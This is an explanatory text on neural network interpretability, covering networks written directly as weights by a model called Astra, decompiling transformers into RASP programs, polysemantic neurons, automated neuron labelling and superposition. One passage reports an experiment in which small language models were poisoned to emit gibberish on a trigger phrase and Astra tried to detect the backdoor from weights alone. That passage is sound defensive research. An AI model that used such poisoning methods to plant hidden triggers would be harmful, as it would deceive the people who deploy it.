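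Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307 from three new attempts. They also asked Astra to write networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, while a network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra was not recalling a network it had seen. The low PPO score is less informative because other researchers have reported PPO scores of about 679 on Breakout, though possibly under different conditions.

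The network takes in 600 numbers (a 10-by-10 grid for each of six kinds of object), passes them through two layers of 32 units, and chooses among six actions. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those six units detect the ball's direction. The other four compute which column the ball will come down in, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Astra, the language model that acted as programmer, described this design when it wrote the weights, so the units have designed meanings.

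Goworek and colleagues compared the weights with those of a network written by Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and those of a network trained with PPO.

| Network | Weights it sets | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Very large weights make a unit behave like a switch, either fully on or fully off. This suggested that the written networks were programs in another form. To test this, the researchers asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to separately translate Astra's network into Python. Both had the weights and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game, and a later check found that neither had done so.

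Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. They also matched Astra's description of the six units, and both showed that the network ignores the bricks. The two models produced matching programs even without being told what the game was. They were equally successful with three weaker written networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and reproduced those networks' mistakes, so a network can evidently be easy to read even if it plays badly.

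Two things weaken the inference that design made these networks readable. Goworek and colleagues did not run the same translation test on a PPO-trained network, so they showed a large difference in the weights but did not compare how well the two kinds of network translate. The written networks are also very sparse, and training that forces most weights to zero tends to make networks easier to read too. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for the replication, which nobody has reviewed independently, and most of its results come from one to five runs.

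### Tasks that nobody can write down

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) accepts that writing such a network is a real ability but argues that it consists of compiling an algorithm the model has already designed. The scores of earlier models fit this account, since those models could state a good strategy before they could turn it into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout but a network that scored only 31.

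Most tasks that people train networks for have strategies that are harder to state. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any of the images. The network had the same two layers of 32 units. Each time, Astra designed a first layer that detects strokes, loops, and ink in certain regions, and a second layer that matches these features against several versions of each digit.

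The written networks averaged 50% accuracy on 10,000 test images over three attempts. A simple template method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, gets 82%, and a trained network of the same shape gets 97%. The written networks recognised most zeros and ones, but only about a fifth of the nines.

Each detector had a designed meaning, but the networks were still wrong half the time. Most people can recognise a nine but can't write down rules that separate every nine from every four, whereas training can find weights that separate them without anyone stating the rules. People tend to use training for such tasks. Comparing a written Breakout player with a trained language model therefore mixes two differences, because the networks were made differently and the language model also performs a task that nobody has written a program for.

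### Reading weights that training produced

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of trained networks and asked what each network was for. Without tools, Astra identified one as a Breakout player from its 17,253 weights, with 99% confidence. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game for four trained networks on all three attempts, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

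This success depends heavily on human-supplied labels. Each input stands for one square of the grid and one kind of object, such as "agent" or "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) uses a few lines of Python to turn the first layer into a map of where each kind of object matters. On the map for Breakout, the paddle shows up as a line along the bottom. This pattern follows from the chain rule, because the gradient for a weight w from an input to a unit h includes the factor ∂h/∂w, which is zero whenever the input is zero. If an object never appears on a square, the weights from the corresponding input get no gradient and keep their small starting values.

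Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that the original experiment had not used and asked Astra about each one three times. It recovered the layout every time but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player actually has to hit them using the "do nothing" action. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described the movements almost exactly, but never identified the ship as the source of the bullets and called the game Frogger all three times. The third was a shooting game in which "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra inferred this in one of three attempts, reasoning that a player who never leaves the middle row must use those actions for something else.

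Language models were harder still. The researchers trained small ones with 190 million parameters and poisoned some to produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. Astra, reading only the weights, picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added only at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which could be chance. It also chose the malicious one from a pair of adapters (sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) in 23 of 32 cases. But it never found the trigger phrase or described the bad behaviour. In one set of attempts, it found real evidence of some rare tokens but wrongly took them for the trigger, when they probably came from the gibberish.

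One of the more encouraging results came from the experiment on language models' middle layers. Astra identified every attention head that copies earlier text in three small language models, with no false identifications, while working without the input and output layers. Maier regards this result as the strongest part of the experiment, though Astra used a method that human researchers had already published.

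Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a trained language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. With Python and a limited number of test runs, Astra traced the loops to a single direction that the MLP blocks of two layers write into the residual stream. It removed that direction by editing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. The edit reduced the looping without improving the model's mathematical ability, and the gain in score is much smaller under other sampling settings. Even so, the repair is recognisably debugging, because the fault was visible in the output, where people know what they want, and Astra traced it to a cause inside the network.

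### Programs recovered from trained transformers

If a trained network has learned something as simple as a short RASP program, it should be possible to run Tracr's process in reverse. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), using small transformers with one to four layers, trained in the ordinary way.

The decompilation method first rewrites the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path information can take through the network. This step is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but the program can be enormous. The method then deletes every line that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select the same token". A decompilation counts as successful if, on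 at least 90% of inputs, the program's answer matches the network's at every position scored in training.

In one task, the network has to find the most frequent letter in a string. A four-layer network for this task was first rewritten as a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning cut to 3. The short program counts how often each letter occurs and passes the counts directly to the output.

Another network copies a list with no repeated items. Its program labels each position with the item just before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current item. To continue after 23 in the list 14, 23, 6, 9, it finds the position labelled 23 and outputs the 6 there.

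The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150, to see whether they had learned a method that also works on longer inputs. The results below are for the network that generalised best on each task.

| Result | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised and decompiled | 8: most frequent letter, majority of bits, three interleaved majorities, sorting, counting up, copying without repeated items, copying in reverse, copying without repeated pairs | 9, including brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep |
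| Generalised but did not decompile | none | 5, including brackets nested up to 3 deep |
| Neither | 3: copying with repeats, binary addition, whether the number of 1s is odd or even | 3, including strings of even length with an even number of 1s |

In the formal languages, the network has to say which symbols could come next, for example whether a closing bracket is allowed.

Huang and colleagues take the failures as evidence that networks which do not generalise are unlikely to contain a short program. That is plausible, but generalisation and successful decompilation are less closely linked than the table suggests. When they retrained networks from ten random starting points, the method decompiled two of the ten for interleaved majorities, although none generalised, and only seven of the ten for copying without repeated pairs, although all generalised. The method can also fail because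 layer normalisation matters to a network, as it did for the five languages in the middle row. Six other networks were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and the method failed on three of them even when the program had to match only on short inputs.

In the repeated training runs, all ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task gave the same program, but they had seven different arrangements of the parts that carried it out. A label for a head in one network might therefore be useless in another, even if both had learned the same algorithm.

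The recovered programs are readable largely because their variables are lists of tokens or positions, whose meanings people had fixed in advance. The labelled grids supplied such meanings for the game networks. In both cases, researchers gave meaning to the inside of a network by tracing it back to inputs or outputs that people had designed. As with the faulty `average` function, they also had to know the task before they could call a recovered program correct.

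### A designed chip studied without its plans

These attempts look for meaning in networks that nobody designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording instead studied a designed system, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I, as though it were a brain. Engineers had designed every part of the chip. The researchers had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so they could record or alter anything in it, as someone can with a network's weights and activations.

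The researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Each of the remaining 186 stopped only one game. The transistors perform simple functions, such as forming part of a circuit that adds numbers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some are specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. Only one of the three games tested happened to need them.

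Recording the transistors' activity was misleading in a similar way. Some switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was not directly connected with brightness. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors at once did better, finding patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But the researchers recognised these patterns by comparing them with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

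Jonas and Kording say that it would have helped to control exactly which code the chip was running, or to know that processors contain adders and search for one. They recorded only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and used tools from neuroscience, where an electrical engineer would have started with a different approach. The experiment shows that these methods can miss meanings that certainly exist, not that people cannot reverse engineer a chip. So when similar methods find no meaning in a neural network, that alone is weak evidence that the network has none.

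The chip also shows that designed meaning may belong to a larger unit than the one being inspected. No single transistor stands for a number or a character in a game. The engineers assigned meanings to registers and adders, and the games' programmers assigned further meanings to locations in memory. A neuron could also be too small a unit to carry a meaning, or it could be the wrong part to examine.

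### Design, training and task

Neurons can have designed meanings if someone assigns the meanings and the record of them stays accurate. Ordinary training provides neither an author nor a record. Tracr's sorting network had both until training made part of the record wrong.

Whether researchers can work out a functional meaning afterwards seems to depend heavily on the task. If a short program can do the task and the network has learned that program, researchers may be able to find it. No short program is known for language, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as one. Parts of a model might still be, since researchers have found attention heads in real language models that copy text in essentially the same way as the network for lists without repeated items.

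## Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things

Researchers who want to know what a trained network represents often start with single neurons, the smallest parts that could plausibly work like variables. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from InceptionV1, a Google network that classifies photographs. Neuron 55 in layer 4e has a high value for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

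Olah and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. To check whether it detects a visual detail they share, such as a pair of shiny round shapes, the researchers used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the neuron's value. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no feature common to all of them. The researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

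"Unrelated" here means unrelated as far as people can tell. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that networks may also use concepts that don't match any human category, and that few researchers have studied these. By contrast, according to the survey, a neuron for "blue" would have to have a high value whenever the word is "blue" and a value close to zero otherwise, and changing that value would have to push the network's output towards or away from blue things.

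### Broad, context-dependent and successive meanings

A neuron that responds to very different inputs may still have only one meaning. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads seen from any angle. A dog in profile looks very different from a dog facing the camera, but "dog head" describes both. A broad label like this is imprecise, but it is correct whenever the neuron's value is high.

Dependence on context is also different from polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to "bank" in a passage about rivers but not in one about money might be responding to only one of the word's meanings.

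The closest parallel in software is a register such as RDX, which holds unrelated variables at different times. The compiler's location lists record which variable it holds at each point in the program. Neuron 55 has no such list, and more than one of its meanings can apply at once, since a photograph of a cat sitting on a car could raise its value for both reasons.

A polysemantic neuron breaks the guarantee that each name has one meaning at a time. It also breaks the guarantee that different things are stored separately, because a researcher who sets neuron 55 to zero to stop the network detecting cats also removes whatever it contributes to detecting cars. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks share neurons between features, an arrangement called superposition, because this lets them represent more features than they have neurons.

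### A label that changed with the dataset

When the programmer debugging `average` printed `i` and got 3, they already knew what the 3 counted. A researcher who prints neuron 55 might get 7.2, but they have to look at the photograph to find out whether that value came from a cat or a car, and the photograph would have shown them this without the neuron.

Researchers often label a neuron by running many inputs through the network and looking for a pattern among those that give it the highest values. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that this method can go badly wrong. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. Their "neurons" were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces to represent a whole sentence, not neurons inside an MLP block.

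The Quora questions that gave neuron 221 its highest values were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that did so began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a bomber on 15 September 1940. In the sentences from novels that did so, characters were taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron confidently, but each collection would have led to a different label.

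To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether the sentences had high values or were drawn at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
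| At random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The most troubling result is that a random direction looked as meaningful as a neuron, though there is no reason to expect it to stand for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the collection. Neuron 221 might have three meanings, or none that a label could capture, and we can't tell which from the top ten sentences.

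The study also found some stable meanings. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four collections, although chance alone would produce almost none.

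### A breakpoint that usually stops for the wrong reason

A researcher can also set a breakpoint that halts the network whenever a particular neuron "fires", meaning its value passes some threshold. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses zero as the threshold.

Suppose the researcher is interested in concept A, which is present at 0.1% of tokens, and has found a neuron that fires on 90% of those tokens. An unrelated concept B is present at 0.5% of tokens, and the neuron fires on 80% of those. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that A and B never occur together and the neuron fires on nothing else. Over a million tokens, the breakpoint behaves as follows.

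| Concept present | Tokens | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Neither | 994,000 | 0 |

The share of stops that concern A is

P(A | stop) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 0.8) = 0.0009 / 0.0049 ≈ 18%.

A researcher who tested the neuron only on examples of A would think it a good detector, since it fires on nine in ten of them. But when the neuron is used as a breakpoint, B causes more than four in five of the stops, mainly because B is five times as common as A. The breakpoint `break 4 if i == n` avoids this problem because its condition refers directly to the variables the programmer cares about. GDB also warns the user if a name in the condition has no meaning, whereas the researcher gets no warning when the neuron fires on B instead of A.

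A higher threshold helps if A raises the neuron's value more than B does. If the new threshold caught 50% of A and 10% of B, each would cause 500 stops. Half the stops would then concern A, but the researcher would miss half the cases of A.

Adding a second neuron to the condition can make it more selective. Suppose another neuron fires on 90% of A and 1% of B, independently of the first. Requiring both to fire gives 810 stops for A and 40 for B, so 95% of stops concern A. The network can therefore contain precise information about A even if the first neuron alone is a poor indicator of it.

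### Labels for every neuron

Labelling neurons by hand is slow, and large models have hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes their three-step procedure.

1. One copy of GPT-4, the explainer, reads the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, that give the neuron its highest values. It also sees the value at each token, and it writes a short explanation.
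2. Another copy, the simulator, reads the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's value at each token.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

If aₜ is the actual value at token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²].

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means that the explanation did not help predict the neuron's activity.

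OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and the average was 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply in larger models. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain, alternately writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The size of the gap suggests that neurons were not the best units to label, although the search was designed to raise the score and so was bound to favour directions.

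The following year, the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the Meta model described earlier. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that this cost about $21,000. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative values, so each neuron got one label for its positive values and another for its negative values. A model wrote 25 candidates for each label, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Transluce also uses the labels in a tool for inspecting and steering the model.

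Candidate explanations for the same neuron could differ widely. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, one was based on specific terms related to technical information and scored 0.01, while another was based on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated labels averaged 0.61. Labels by a human expert, one of the researchers, averaged 0.55, even though the expert could check the score and revise them. However, Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on similar automated labels. With a simulator that had no such training, the automated labels averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. The automated labels still scored higher, but a label's score evidently depends a good deal on which simulator is used.

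### What a middling score means

The square of a label's correlation score gives the share of the variation in its neuron's value that a straight-line prediction accounts for. That share is about 37% for a label that scores 0.61 and about 14% for one that scores 0.38. These figures apply to the text used for scoring, which in Transluce's case was the 20 excerpts with the neuron's highest values and 5 random ones. They are weak evidence of how well a label predicts moderate values, which Choi and colleagues note sometimes matter to the model's behaviour.

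A label can also score well while missing half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose that 5% of the tokens used for scoring concern cats and another 5% concern cars, and that a neuron has the value 1 on all of them and 0 everywhere else. Its label says only "cats", and the simulator applies the label perfectly. The correlation is

r = (0.05 − 0.05 × 0.10) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.69,

which is above Transluce's average. A completely correct label might score lower, if the simulator recognised every cat but couldn't predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each.

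Someone who reads the label "references to the Bible, score 0.6" can't tell whether it is right but imprecise, or right about only one of the neuron's several meanings. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest superposition as a possible cause. To use such a neuron as a breakpoint, a researcher would need to know how often it fires on unrelated text, which the score doesn't measure.

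*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The first checked whether a neuron fires on all the text its label covers and on no other text. The second checked whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

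Part of the problem is the assumption that each neuron should have one label. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several AI agents to sort the inputs that activate a neuron into groups, describe each group, and revise the descriptions against the neuron's actual values. The resulting explanations predict those values significantly better than explanations written in a single pass. Having several descriptions suits a polysemantic neuron, but someone who halts the network and reads the neuron's value still needs to look at the input to know which description applies.

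### Neurons with one clear role

Some neurons come close to having a single meaning. The best-documented examples in InceptionV1 are its curve detectors, which each respond to curves at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence for this reading. For example, when they rotate an image of a curve, one detector gradually stops firing and the detector for the next angle starts. Later neurons that respond to circles and spirals use the curve detectors as inputs. The researchers also set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their understanding of how it works, and it behaved much like the trained ones. They don't rule out that something else occasionally activates these neurons, but they expect such cases to be rare or weak.

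In language models, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that stand for particular people, places and other entities. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person's grandmother. For each of 200 popular entities, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They ranked the neurons by

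S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

where z is the neuron's value relative to its usual range on 399 general prompts. The highest-ranked neuron is one whose value is both unusual and consistent across prompts about the entity.

The clearest results came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Barack Obama's was neuron 10941 in layer 2, and it usually remained the top neuron when the researchers misspelled or rephrased his name. Multiplying this neuron's value by −3 cut the model's score on facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Trump fell only from 1.0 to 0.996. The same kind of test succeeded for 131 of the 200 neurons.

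The researchers then tried to make the model recall an entity that the prompt didn't mention. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave that position an average of the vectors for many entities, and set one entity's neuron. They used the 109 questions for which the right answer had been among the model's five most likely next tokens when the prompt included the real name. Setting the right neuron brought the answer back into the top five for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they set no neuron or another entity's neuron. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities, and using the top five neurons raised this to 42.

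This is close to setting a named variable, but the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each entity, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is, and the effects were weaker in the six other models they tested. Some neurons also ranked first for more than one entity, such as one for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. These pairs are related, so the neurons may have broad meanings, but a change meant for the city could also affect the club. The method also starts from an entity and looks for a neuron, so it reveals less about what else might activate that neuron in ordinary text.

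The neuron seems to point to facts rather than contain them. Yona and colleagues describe it as an access point to circuits spread through the model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) similarly suggests that an edit can change a fact by interrupting a necessary step in its retrieval, even if the fact isn't stored at the edited location.

Clear neurons may become more numerous as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta Neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. They ran two models on the same text and kept pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation. In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N as

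R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

With α at 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while other neurons showed little selectivity at any size. The researchers suggest that dedicated neurons represent a network's most useful features, while the remaining features are mixed across other neurons. They had to measure selectivity indirectly because there is no agreed test for whether a neuron has a single meaning.

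One Rosetta Neuron worked well as a filter for JavaScript, a task similar to a conditional breakpoint. Dravid and colleagues took a collection of functions in several programming languages and selected those that gave the neuron its highest values, taking as many as there were JavaScript functions in the collection. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items that are selected.) Another neuron that activates on JavaScript scored 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.06 of a random selection, apparently because it responds to web programming in general. The filter judged whole functions, which is easier than deciding at a single token, but it shows that the false stops in the invented example are not inevitable.

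### How much networks depend on clear neurons

If clear neurons did most of a network's work, a debugger could display them and ignore the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this idea in three networks that classify images. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

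where μ_max is the unit's average value for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.8 on cats and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The researchers then ablated units by setting them to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's loss changed.

Morcos and colleagues found that units that responded selectively to one class were no more important than less selective ones. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095 in a network that reads handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network for small colour photographs, mostly because of the early layers. However, a unit can have a clear meaning without being selective for a class. A curve detector would probably have a low selectivity score, since curves appear in many kinds of object, and Morcos and colleagues say that their results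 may not apply to such features.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews later tests, which gave mixed results. One group found that ablating a selective unit lowers accuracy on some classes and raises it on others, so overall accuracy can hide the effect. Another group ablated many units together and found signs that selectivity is useful, perhaps because several units perform the same function and the rest can compensate when only one is removed. A study of language models found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating other units.

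Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity:

L′ = L − α · (average selectivity).

A negative α lowers class selectivity. In one network, this raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. In another, average selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2 percentage points. Raising selectivity made every network perform worse. Image classifiers evidently don't need units that favour one class. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) further suggests that studying the class selectivity of single neurons may be a misleading distraction.

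A network may use its clear neurons even if it could have worked without them. Dravid and colleagues found that ablating the whole Rosetta population sharply degraded a model. A single neuron's effect, however, is easy to miss in the average loss. If a neuron matters at only 0.1% of tokens, and ablating it raises the loss there by 2, the average loss rises by just 0.002. Yona and colleagues could detect the Obama neuron's effect because they asked the model about Obama.

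Morcos and colleagues found that ablating units with no obvious meaning damaged image classifiers just as much as ablating units with a clear one. When debugging, researchers therefore can't assume that the neurons with clear labels are responsible for a fault, even though they can trace some behaviours through individual neurons, as Arora and colleagues do.

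## Superposition, or storing more features than there are dimensions

A language model probably has to represent far more features than any of its layers has neurons. Its training text mentions thousands of people, places and programming languages, and almost all of them are absent from any particular sentence. Superposition is a way of storing such features in a small space. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the layer's activations are the sum

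h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. There are n features, but h is a list of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, use a definition with a further condition, that a single decoding rule must recover every feature's strength to within a stated error.

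### Two features on one number

The smallest example in the survey has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The layer stores h = x₁ − x₂. The next layer can recover x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This works unless both features are on, in which case h is 0 and both seem to be off.

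The expected squared error of this scheme is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and treating the second as always off gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on 1% of the time, the two errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Superposition therefore suits sparse features (those that are rarely on), because two of them coincide much less often than either one occurs.

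The ReLU is essential for recovering the features. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout of h accounts for at most half the variation in either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly.

### Directions that are nearly at right angles

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m.

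The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers wide, so the typical overlap there is about 1/64, which puts the two directions about one degree away from a right angle. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), by a standard bound, so about e^(mε²/4) directions can fit with no overlap above ε. For m = 4,096 and ε = 0.2, that is more than 10¹⁷ directions.

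The overlaps are small, but they cannot all disappear. For n directions of length 1, their squares must satisfy

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different features. How much harm they do depends on how many features are on at once. Imagine a million features with random directions in those 4,096 dimensions, 100 of them on at strength 1. A researcher reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with its direction. For an absent feature, the 100 small overlaps typically add up to about √(100/4096) ≈ 0.16, and they seldom exceed 0.5. But with a million features to check, about 700 absent ones will read above 0.5, compared with the 100 that are really on. A threshold of 0.7 would leave only about four false reports and miss about three real features. That fix works because every feature in the example has the same strength. A feature that is on at strength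 0.3 would usually fall below either threshold.

### A network that learned to share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their toy network squeezes n feature strengths into m numbers and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of constants called biases. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss weights the error on each feature by its importance Iᵢ and adds up the results over many inputs:

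L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always on, the trained network gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it also represented less important ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in the two-feature example. When the features were very sparse, none had a dimension to itself. Without the ReLU, the network represented no more than five features at any level of sparsity.

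The reason is clearest for inputs with only one feature on, at strength 1. Their contribution to the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The loss has two parts. One falls when the network represents a feature, and the other rises when features interfere with each other. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive overlaps. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and representing extra features never reduces the total.

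### Five features in a plane

When Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature on 5% of the time, the best solution arranged the features as a regular pentagon. A simplified version has five directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. If each feature is read with a dot product, a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the readings of the other two.

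| Features on, at strength 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer when only one feature is on. When features 2 and 5 are both on, it misses both and wrongly detects feature 1. Because w₂ + w₅ equals 0.62 times w₁, the two numbers in h are exactly what they would be if feature 1 were on alone at strength 0.62, so no better way of reading the activations would help.

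The network's own decoder makes the same mistake, but only rarely, because few inputs have more than one feature on. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more are on together in 2.3% of inputs. At 1%, this falls to 0.1%. On the far more common inputs with one feature on, a negative bias suppresses the false readings of 0.31. Because collisions are rare, they add little to the average loss that training minimises.

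Someone debugging the network is usually interested in one input, so an average over many inputs doesn't help, and they may be looking at only one reading. Suppose exactly one of the five features is on, with any strength from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the reading for feature 1 is between 0.1 and 0.3. There is only a 13% chance that feature 1 is on. Otherwise, one of its two neighbours is on at a higher strength. Printing all five readings would show which feature is on, because that feature's reading would be the largest. In a language model, that would require knowing the directions of all the other features.

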